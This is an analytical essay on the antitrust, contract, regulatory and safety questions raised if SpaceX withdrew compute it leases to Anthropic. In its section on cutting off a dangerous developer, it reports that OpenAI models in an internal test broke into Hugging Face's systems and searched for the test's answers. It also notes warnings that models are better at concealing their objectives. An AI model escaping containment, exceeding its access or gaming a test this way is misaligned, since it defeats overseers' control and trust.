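SpaceX could end Anthropic's service as the contracts allow and still break competition law. Winning an antitrust case would be worth more to Anthropic than winning a contract case, because American courts triple the damages in private antitrust cases and can order a company to stop the conduct. But Anthropic would have to prove that SpaceX has a monopoly or is close to getting one, and the evidence for either is weak.

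### The freedom to turn a customer away

American law generally lets a company choose its customers. Colgate, a soap maker, refused to supply shops that undercut its resale prices, and the government prosecuted it. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Colgate in *United States v. Colgate & Co* (1919), holding that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, leaves a company free to choose its customers "in the absence of any intent to create or maintain a monopoly".

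The freedom covers decisions a company makes alone. If OpenAI paid SpaceX to drop Anthropic, or two suppliers agreed to drop it together, Anthropic could sue under section 1 of the Act, which covers agreements, without showing that any of the companies had a monopoly. Only section 2 applies to a supplier that acts alone, and it forbids monopolising a market or attempting to.

The Court has sometimes found that a refusal broke section 2. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), a newspaper that reached nearly every home in an Ohio town turned away advertisers who also used the new local radio station. A dominant compute supplier would be doing much the same if it threatened to cut off customers who also rented from a competitor. In *Otter Tail* (1973), a Midwestern electricity company refused to sell wholesale power to towns that tried to set up their own supply, or to carry other producers' power to them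 over its lines. The towns had no practical alternative.

*Aspen Skiing* (1985) is closer to a compute cut-off. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller competitor, Highlands, owned the fourth. For years they had sold a joint ticket for all four. The larger company then demanded a bigger share of the revenue and ended the joint ticket when Highlands refused. It would not even sell Highlands its lift tickets at full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against the larger company, which had given up profitable sales, apparently to weaken a competitor.

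The Court narrowed this exception considerably in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A 1996 law required Verizon, New York's main local telephone company, to share its network with competitors. A law firm that used AT&T complained that Verizon served its own customers first and filled competitors' orders late or not at all. The Court rejected the antitrust claim and placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of what section 2 covers. Creighton and Jacobson (2012) note that even the three justices outside the majority did not defend *Aspen*.

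Anthropic would still have a stronger case than Verizon's competitors did, because SpaceX rents to Anthropic by choice, while Verizon shared its network because the law forced it to. The ski company turned down its normal retail price from a rival, and SpaceX would look equally suspicious if it turned down a market rent from Anthropic. The ski company also refused to sell its rival something it sold to the public, as SpaceX would if it cut off Anthropic but kept renting GPUs to Google. Schoen (2018) argues for judging a refusal against the supplier's earlier dealings or its dealings with other customers, and SpaceX has a record of both.

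In *Trinko*, the Court was also reluctant to intervene because telephone regulators had already penalised Verizon. No regulator polices the supply of compute in this way, so a judge would give that reason less weight in a dispute over compute.

### What Anthropic would have to prove

Federal courts in California, where Anthropic is based, apply a demanding version of *Aspen*. In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals asked whether Qualcomm had ended a voluntary and profitable relationship, and whether it still sold the same product to similar customers. It also asked whether Qualcomm's only conceivable purpose was to give up profit now in order to earn more later by excluding competitors.

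| What Anthropic would have to show | In its favour | Against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monopoly power, or a dangerous probability of gaining it | Few suppliers can deliver hundreds of thousands of connected GPUs quickly | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others rent out similar capacity |
| A voluntary and profitable relationship | Anthropic reportedly paid about $5 billion in the third quarter | Both companies kept the right to leave |
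| Continued sales to similar customers | SpaceX also rents to Google and Reflection AI | Their chips and prices may differ |
| No purpose except exclusion | SpaceX left the machines idle or refused a higher rent | SpaceX needed them for Grok or had a better offer |
| Harm to competition, not just to Anthropic | Customers would have one fewer leading model | OpenAI and Google would still compete |

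Monopoly power is the hardest of these to prove. Courts generally look for a market share of about 65%. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold two-thirds of the cloud market, so SpaceX cannot have more than a third. Anthropic would need to persuade a judge that the market is narrower, perhaps covering only large connected blocks of GPUs available within a few months. SpaceX's statements about the shortage of frontier compute and how fast it builds would support that argument. But Anthropic's contracts with Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda would be good evidence that it has alternatives.

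Anthropic could instead accuse SpaceX of trying to monopolise the market for AI models. It would have to prove that SpaceX intended to gain a monopoly and had a realistic chance of getting one. Grok trails the leading models, so a cut-off would be more likely to help OpenAI or Google dominate the market than to help SpaceX do so.

The claim would also be weaker if SpaceX used the machines to train Grok instead, because training a better model is a reason other than exclusion, even though SpaceX hopes it will take customers from Claude. Some lower courts recognise a separate duty to share an "essential facility", one that competitors can't reasonably duplicate, but the Supreme Court has never adopted it. Colossus would be unlikely to qualify while other companies are building comparable sites for Anthropic.

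Even a weak case could affect whether SpaceX would profit from a cutoff. In the earlier example, Anthropic lost $20 billion in sales. If half of that would have been profit, triple damages would come to $30 billion, and a 10% chance of having to pay them would cost SpaceX $3 billion on average. Grok would then need to win 61% of the lost sales for SpaceX to break even, up from 31%. With a 1% chance, Grok would need to win only 34%.

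Anthropic may soon have another legal route. California has enacted its own ban on monopolisation, which applies from 2027, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

An existing lawsuit about compute challenges the terms of supply rather than a cut-off. In October 2025, eleven people filed *Bryant et al. v. Microsoft Corporation*, a proposed class action. They accuse Microsoft of using an exclusive contract to restrict OpenAI's computing power while developing competing products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Caused OpenAI to Inflate ChatGPT Prices, Suit Says*. They say this made OpenAI charge up to 200 times more than its competitors. A win would be of limited help to Anthropic, because the claim attacks a contract between two companies, which is easier to challenge than one company's decision to stop supplying.

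### European rules for dominant suppliers

EU law forbids companies from abusing a dominant position, and its threshold for dominance is lower than in the United States. European courts presume that a company is dominant if it has at least 50% of a market, and the European Commission seldom finds dominance below 40%. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. It can act against a compute cut-off at a data centre in Memphis if the cut-off would have immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects in Europe, where Anthropic also sells Claude.

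European judges have been harder on suppliers that drop an existing customer. In *Commercial Solvents* (1974), the dominant maker of a chemical used in a tuberculosis drug decided to make the drug itself and stopped supplying an Italian manufacturer. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that this was an abuse of its dominant position. So if SpaceX were dominant, wanting the machines for Grok would be a weaker excuse in Europe than in California.

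SpaceX could, however, point out that the Italian manufacturer needed only about 5–6% of the chemical company's output, while Anthropic's estimated 750 megawatts are at least a quarter of the capacity SpaceX expects to have at the end of 2026. In *BP v Commission* (1978), a case from the 1973 oil crisis, the Court let a supplier favour its regular customers over an occasional one during a shortage. That ruling would help Anthropic against a newcomer who wanted the same machines, but the Court did not decide how a supplier should divide scarce goods between a customer and itself.

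A company seeking access for the first time faces a stricter test, which comes from *Bronner* (1998). A small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network, the only one in the country. The Court said a refusal would be an abuse only if all of the following were true:

- it was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper
- the owner had no objective justification
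- the service was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute

In *Bronner*, the newspaper could use the post, shops and kiosks, even if they were less convenient. Being too small to afford its own delivery network did not help its case, because the test was whether a second network would be viable for a newspaper as large as the owner's. Colossus would not count as indispensable under this test, because Amazon and Google supply Anthropic on a similar scale. Anthropic could answer that no substitute is available within 90 days, but *Bronner* is mainly about whether an alternative is viable, not how soon it is available. Lawyers disagree about how far the test applies to a supplier that ends an existing contract.

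In its *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that a dominant company's refusal to give access to its platform can be an abuse even if the platform is not indispensable, provided the company built it for others to use as well as itself. Italy's competition authority had fined Google €102 million for refusing to let an Italian app for finding electric-car chargers work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. Google could still justify a refusal if access would endanger the platform's security or was technically impossible. If it only needed time to write the software, it had to do so within a reasonable period and could charge for the work.

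Amazon's and Google's clouds fit that description because both companies built them to rent out, and so do the new sites SpaceX is building for tenants. Colossus 1 does not fit as well, because xAI built it to train Grok. Unlike a software platform, a busy GPU also can't serve Claude and Grok at once. These distinctions matter only if the supplier is dominant, a requirement that *Android Auto* did not change. Legal 500 reports that the Commission adopted new guidance on how dominant companies exclude competitors in the third quarter of 2026. The courts, however, have the final say on how to interpret the treaty.

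### The EU Data Act

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier for customers in the EU to leave a cloud provider. A provider can't require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. After the notice period, the provider normally has 30 days to help the customer move, and must keep the service running during that time. If moving within 30 days isn't technically feasible, the provider can take up to seven months. From 12 January 2027, it can no longer charge for switching, including for moving data out.

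These rules apply when a supplier tries to stop a customer from leaving. They do not require a supplier to keep a customer it wants to drop, or to find that customer GPUs elsewhere. The supplier can still charge a penalty for leaving a fixed-term contract early, so the Act would not simply release a customer from years of minimum payments.

The Act may not cover an arrangement like Colossus. It applies to services that give customers on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources, whereas Anthropic has leased a whole data centre in Tennessee. Some of the Act's obligations also do not apply to services built mainly to one customer's specifications. The Act is more likely to help a European business that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud and wants to move its own data elsewhere.

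### Cloud and partnership inquiries

In November 2025 the European Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on the largest platforms. It aimed to finish both within about twelve months. A third investigation, due to take about eighteen months, is examining whether those duties suit cloud computing. SpaceX is not a target of any of the three.

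Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished a study of the cloud market in July 2025. The study found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British customers' spending, and it recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let the CMA write rules for them. Separately, the CMA decided in 2024 that it could not review Amazon's or Google's investment in Anthropic as a merger, and in March 2025 it decided the same about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. In Amazon's case this was partly because Anthropic's British revenue was below £70 million, a limit Anthropic has probably passed since.

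The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff report on the same three partnerships in January 2025. Staff warned that the deals could restrict other developers' access to compute, make it harder for the AI partner to switch suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about a competitor. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Two months later, the Justice Department dropped its proposal in the Google search case to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic had argued that a forced sale would harm it.

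These inquiries mostly concern investments, exclusivity and switching costs. SpaceX has no known stake in Anthropic and no exclusive right to supply it, so the partnership reviews would probably not have covered its lease.

### Promises competitors could make to each other

Competition law also limits what developers could do to protect one another's compute. A promise that one company makes alone, such as Musk's in July, is not an agreement, so it raises no problem under section 1. SpaceX and Anthropic could also put longer notice periods into their contracts, since a supplier and its customer have to agree on terms to trade.

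The risk grows when several competitors sign the same promise. American courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit output. A joint promise not to sabotage anyone's compute keeps machines running and models on sale, so it should usually fall under the rule of reason, though its details could still make it illegal.

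| Joint promise | Likely effect | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give a competitor at least six months' notice | More reliable supply | Low |
| Let an outside auditor check deliveries | More reliable supply | Low, if the auditor doesn't pass capacity figures to competitors |
| Charge the same rent, or cap it | Less competition on price | High |
| Not bid for chips or sites that another signatory wants | Less competition between buyers | High |
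| Divide scarce chips in fixed shares | Competitors settle each other's output | High |
| Pause work when a model fails a safety test | Fewer or later models | High |

Some of these terms would be safer in a contract between one supplier and one customer than in an agreement among suppliers. SpaceX and Anthropic could agree in a lease on a price formula, or on how to share a shortage at one site. If Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX agreed on the same formula together, it would look like price-fixing. A joint promise that let suppliers reclaim compute from any developer that moved too fast would also turn protection against sabotage into an agreement on how fast developers can move.

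Agreements to slow down carry much more legal risk. Nicholas Felstead, a specialist in antitrust and AI policy, explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) that a joint pause is in form an agreement not to develop and release products, so a court could condemn it without considering the developers' reasons. He compares three ways to arrange for developers to pause after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Letting each developer decide for itself carries little risk but would also have little effect. Having each sign a separate contract with a common auditor that orders the pauses is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. A formal mutual commitment is the riskiest, because the notification, verification and penalties that would make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement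 exists.

Safety might not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a developer's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against years of litigation. In an earlier article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), he applies the same reasoning to OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but its promise to assist another project would require that project's consent, and the two might then be making an illegal agreement to limit output.

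### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, for allegedly agreeing to improve their models more slowly. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, makes one claim under section 1 and seeks triple damages and an order to end the agreement (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs say the companies made the agreement in public. Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay on 12 September, and Musk, Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed it the same day.

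Competitors can agree with an essay without agreeing to restrict output. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which commits SpaceX to nothing, and Altman committed OpenAI only to the first step of Amodei's plan, outside evaluators working inside the companies. The plaintiffs' allegation that representatives of the companies had met regularly since July is potentially stronger evidence. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement signed by executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The statement asked governments to act, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). American law generally protects competitors who lobby together.

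The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. They argue that they pay the same price for models that will improve more slowly than they would have under competition, but concede that the effect has not yet reached any product. Legal 500 reports that Judge Rita Lin recently dismissed comparable claims by consumers that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed.

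SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and invoke arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this, as Koenig reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (2026). A judge refused to separate it, as Mathur-Ashton reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026). That ruling did not settle whether the companies had an agreement. Levine gives 23 December as the date of the first case conference.

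The plaintiffs accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down, and that the companies may ask Congress for an exemption. They object to collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut." That argument would not stop each developer from publishing its own promise not to cut off a competitor. But a court could treat the promises as an agreement if one developer made its promise conditional on the others making theirs.

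In November, four nonprofits filed a lawsuit asking a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If the nonprofits won, the companies would slow down under a court order rather than through a conspiracy between competitors.

### Permission for safety cooperation, and whom it would protect

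Amodei recognised the antitrust problem in his essay and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Both men's companies later signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but it is not a waiver.

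Felstead argues that policymakers already have most of the tools they need. Developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it comments on a specific plan before they carry it out. The Justice Department and the FTC could also replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. By June 2026, they had opened a public inquiry into doing so. Congress could copy a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats.

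The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason, and can limit damages to the actual loss. It might cover developers who pooled compute for safety tests, a form of cooperation Felstead lists. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to protect a pause. A promise to keep compute available would not need that amendment, and would probably be a good candidate for a business review because the developers could describe it in a few pages. But a favourable review would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

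Critics worry that such cooperation would protect the leading companies. Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lead lawyer, objects to leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. Felstead shares some of this concern and wants any permission to be narrow enough that companies can't use it as cover for ordinary collusion. Established developers could agree on tests that a smaller competitor can't afford, or use safety meetings to learn one another's release plans.

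Efforts to protect the public are already hard to distinguish from efforts to protect a lead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to detect Chinese companies that distill their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This may keep dangerous capabilities from careless people, but it also hinders cheaper competitors.

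A joint promise about compute could have the same effect. If the largest suppliers promised never to take machines from one another's AI businesses, then in a shortage they would have to take them from other customers, probably start-ups and universities. The suppliers could reduce this problem by offering the same protection to every customer that signs a similar contract, although they would then have fewer machines to take back for themselves.

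## Shortage, government orders and safety as reasons to break the promise

A supplier that cut off a rival's compute to hurt it would probably claim that it needed the chips itself, that the government objected to the rival, or that the rival had become dangerous. In other cases the same claim might be true. Anthropic would lose the same machines either way, but it could plan better if it knew how likely each reason was to arise and whether anyone could tell it from a pretext.

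### How tight compute is

SpaceX could need its chips back without wishing Anthropic harm. Training a larger model takes more GPUs connected at one site, and a developer whose sites are full has to wait for new ones or take machines from somebody else. SpaceX plans to add ten gigawatts in 2027. If construction ran six months late and SpaceX could not delay the next Grok, the machines Anthropic rents would be the largest rented block it could free. SpaceX has not announced such a need, and in November Musk expected Anthropic to rent more.

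Anthropic would be looking for replacement compute in a market with little spare capacity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that AWS capacity for 2027 was "largely sold out" and that customers had already taken much of 2028's, according to The News' *Amazon CEO says AWS Cloud capacity sold out through 2027*. He expects the shortage to last well past 2027. Amazon reserves some capacity for customers without long contracts, but InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that engineers had trouble getting even ordinary servers without such a contract and faced similar limits at other providers.

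Rents are rising too, even for old chips. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that customers renewing multiyear leases of its older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Rents for the H200, a Hopper chip that Anthropic leases from SpaceX, rose 160% between January and late October, according to data from the investment firm a16z cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A Russian account of the same data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), puts the rise at 143%.

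Memory is one of the main bottlenecks, because AI chips need a specialised kind and three companies make about 90% of the world's DRAM. One of them, SK Hynix, expects the shortage to last through 2030 and has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 production (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). In July its chief executive predicted that 2027 would be the "worst year" (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). The head of Micron, another of the three, expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 (Engadget, *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*).

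All of these forecasts come from companies that can charge more when customers expect a shortage, and investors are less sure. SK Hynix's shares lost about half their value between mid-year and late October, partly because investors feared that spending on AI would slow. A market strategist quoted in The Korea Times' *Big Tech earnings to test AI boom amid market turmoil* (2026) thinks the appetite for capital spending is already "slowing rapidly". TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox* argues that orders overstate demand, because developers ask for more power and land than they need to keep their place in the queue. In Britain, applications for grid connections tripled to 125 gigawatts in less than a year. Prices can also reverse quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, rents for two common Nvidia chips fell about 23% below their January level before recovering.

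Still, the evidence that compute will be scarce in 2027 is fairly strong, because it includes signed contracts and rents customers have paid, as well as forecasts. SpaceX therefore gains its right to give notice in the year when it would have the best excuse for taking the machines back and Anthropic would have the most trouble replacing them.

### Telling need from sabotage

SpaceX might give notice and move the machines to Grok because it was short of chips or because it wanted to weaken Claude. Outsiders would see the same events in either case, though SpaceX's conduct would offer some clues about its motive.

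| What to look at | A supplier short of chips | A supplier out to harm a rival | Why it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who loses capacity | Several customers | Only the rival | The rival may have the only block that is large enough |
| Notice | As soon as the supplier knows | The minimum, perhaps just before the rival releases a model | A shortage can come suddenly |
| Help with moving | Withdrawal in stages, extra weeks if needed | None | Engineers may be busy elsewhere |
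| Use of the machines afterwards | Its own work, within days | Left idle, or rented out at a similar price | The supplier's own project may be late |

None of these clues proves or rules out sabotage, but together they can change how likely it looks. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that SpaceX means harm. The observer also thinks a supplier that really needed the machines would take them from Anthropic alone 40% of the time, while a hostile one would do so 90% of the time. The observer's estimate that SpaceX meant harm would then rise to 36% if it took only Anthropic's machines, and fall to 4% if it spread the loss across its tenants.

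Suppose SpaceX also refused to help Anthropic move. If a hostile supplier would refuse 80% of the time, and a supplier that needed the compute itself would refuse 20% of the time, the chance of sabotage would be about 69%. These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes the two signs are independent, but it shows why unequal treatment alone would be weak evidence of sabotage. SpaceX could have an innocent reason to treat Anthropic differently, since Anthropic rents several times as many GPUs as Google does.

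SpaceX's need for compute is the easiest clue to fake. SpaceX decides how large a model to train and when, so it can create a shortage by starting a bigger project. Anthropic could ask for a clause requiring SpaceX to use all its own idle machines before giving notice. An auditor could check compliance without guessing at anyone's motives.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, started using Claude in March 2025. Six months later it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to a summary of Anthropic's court petition in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told every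 federal agency to stop using the company's technology. On 4 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Anthropic two notices, under two laws, naming it a supply-chain risk.

In a post on X in late February, Hegseth had announced a much broader restriction, under which no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have military contracts, so if he had been able to enforce this, each would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. SpaceX, which launches military satellites, could hardly have signed its lease in May.

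The law that Hegseth used gives him less power than that. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, explains in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that an agency can refuse contracts with a risky supplier and bar subcontracts that use that supplier for the agency's work. A cloud company therefore has to keep Claude out of its work for the Pentagon. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* lists duties that contractors may face, including certifications, reports and the removal of Anthropic's products. None of these duties stops a contractor from renting chips to Anthropic.

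The suppliers evidently reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's current commitments with Google and Amazon start in April and May 2026, after the designation, and SpaceX more than doubled its monthly business with Anthropic while the designation was in force. This is good evidence that the designation itself did not deter them, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a direct threat to their own contracts.

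Anthropic has won one of its two court cases and lost the other. In August a federal court in California struck down the designation made under the first law, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, and it remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed similar rulings in three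 major cases since 2018.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning also bears on compute. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority did not require proof that Anthropic meant harm, writing that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Anthropic's petition). The Pentagon was worried about relying on a company that could restrict a product during a military operation. Anthropic similarly relies on SpaceX, which can withdraw its machines whatever its reasons.

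### The June order on Claude

The export-control order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to turn off two new models, restricted a product rather than compute. Export controls usually limit what companies may send abroad, but American rules can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. Anthropic presumably turned the models off for Americans too because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

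The order did not require Amazon, Google or SpaceX to switch off any machines. Anthropic could keep training new models and use the spare capacity to run its older ones. An order to cut off Anthropic's compute would have gone to its suppliers and stopped its research as well as its sales.

But if such an order lasted a year, Anthropic could still lose some of its compute, because lost sales might force it to leave SpaceX so it could keep up its minimum payments to the other suppliers.

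### What a promise is worth when a government objects

A valid government order overrides a private promise. Courts do not make a company carry out a contract when doing so would be illegal, and most large supply contracts excuse a supplier that obeys such an order. If the government lawfully banned SpaceX from renting chips to Anthropic, Musk's promise would give Anthropic almost no protection.

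Informal pressure is a greater concern in SpaceX's case. SpaceX depends on the government for launch contracts and licences, so an official who disliked Anthropic could suggest that it end their contract with ordinary notice, without needing a new law or a court. From January, SpaceX could do so without breaching the contract or giving a reason. Amazon and Google would find it harder to comply because their contracts with Anthropic are mostly non-cancellable.

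Nvidia's sales staff have verbally told cloud companies around the world to provide at least 51% of their services to customers outside China, according to a Financial Times report cited in IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. The rule covers future contracts but not existing leases, so it shows how a signed lease can protect a customer that a supplier would no longer accept.

A supplier might also prompt the government's objection, as Amazon may have done in June. A promise could forbid a supplier from asking officials to act against its customer, but this would block genuine warnings as well as malicious ones. A better promise would require the supplier to tell the customer what it had reported, unless the law prohibited disclosure.

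A promise could still help by limiting how SpaceX responds to a government order. SpaceX could commit to wait for a written order instead of acting on a hint, to tell Anthropic the day the order arrives, to do no more than it requires, and to keep the machines running until the legal deadline. This might give Anthropic a few weeks, enough time to ask a judge to suspend the order.

### Cutting off a dangerous developer

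Musk has reserved the right to take back compute if he decides that Anthropic is harming the world. The first argument for letting a supplier do this is that it can act quickly. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They exploited a previously unknown flaw, reached a machine with internet access and searched for the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. If models like these escaped and their developer could not or would not stop them, the data centre's owner could switch them off within minutes. A regulator would probably take days to learn what was happening.

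A supplier also has a power over a reckless developer that critics and customers lack, because the developer can ignore an open letter but can't train without chips. A promise never to withdraw compute, whatever the tenant did with it, would commit the supplier to helping with work it believed might kill people, and few people would want a company to keep such a promise.

A competitor could always cite safety as an excuse to break the promise. Anthropic warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns that some of its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. SpaceX could quote these warnings in a termination notice. The same reasoning would justify cutting off almost any developer, including OpenAI,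 which has had its own incidents, and SpaceX itself, which trains Grok.

A cut-off would not necessarily make anyone safer. If SpaceX took machines from Claude and trained Grok on them, the amount of frontier training would stay about the same but move to the company that had made the accusation. SpaceX's safety claim would be more believable if it left the machines idle or stopped its own similar work. A cut-off would also interrupt Anthropic's safety research, which uses the same pool of compute.

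Safety-based cut-offs could also make developers less open about safety incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. A developer that expected its compute supplier to use such a report against it would have a reason to publish less, even if no supplier ever cut anyone off.

On balance, a supplier should be able to suspend specific work in an emergency, such as when a model is attacking other computers, because others can check the evidence of the attack. But a competitor should not decide alone that a rival's whole business is too dangerous to supply. That decision requires judging the rival's character and plans, and self-interest distorts this kind of judgment most.

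### Who else could decide

Outside evaluators would know the most about what had happened. In his September essay, Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. Such evaluators could report whether a model had escaped its controls. But Amodei wants them to monitor a company's safety practices, not to rule on its leases. They would also need strict rules about what they could tell a supplier that builds competing models, and the supplier could doubt their independence if the developer chose and paid them.

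Courts are independent of both companies, but they work slowly, and judges seldom have the technical knowledge needed. Anthropic received the Pentagon's notices on 4 March, and more than eight months later two courts had reached different results and the litigation continued. A court can issue a temporary order faster, but in a commercial dispute that order would usually keep the machines running, which is the wrong default if the danger is real.

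A regulator with its own technical staff could act quickly and knowledgeably, and it would have a duty to the public and no product to sell. The United States has no regulator that decides when a developer should lose its compute. The Pentagon dispute shows a risk in creating one, since the California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions. A regulator would need enough independence to refuse if the government wanted to use it to punish a developer.

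A brief suspension followed by a quick ruling from an arbitrator would probably work best, with the evaluators establishing the facts. The supplier would still be tempted to exaggerate, but a false alarm would delay Anthropic by days instead of months.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

A supplier that cut off a rival for safety's sake would be doing something different from what the industry's own calls for restraint propose, though it might cite them in support. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to back an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. According to The Decoder, the statement called for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause, because no company or country wants to slow down alone.

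The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and senior researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta, but they agreed on little beyond the text. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the developers to design the arrangements themselves before the government stepped in.

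The September proposals went further but also called for collective action. Amodei's essay proposed common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from the government. Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

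None of these proposals would have one company restrain another. A shared limit would slow every developer that accepted it, while a cut-off would slow only Anthropic and give its competitors a reason to speed up. Amodei also argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as the lead American companies have over Chinese ones. A supplier that crippled a leading American developer could use up part of that lead without getting any restraint from anyone in return.

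### Why deterrence between states does not carry over

One well-known proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), does treat sabotage as a source of safety. It argues that a state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance through AI would sabotage the project, because the state would be in danger whether the rival succeeded or lost control of its AI. The sabotage could start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. If every state expects this, none should attempt such a bid. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, compares it to nuclear deterrence and argues that it largely exists already. To keep this deterrence stable, the paper recommends that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

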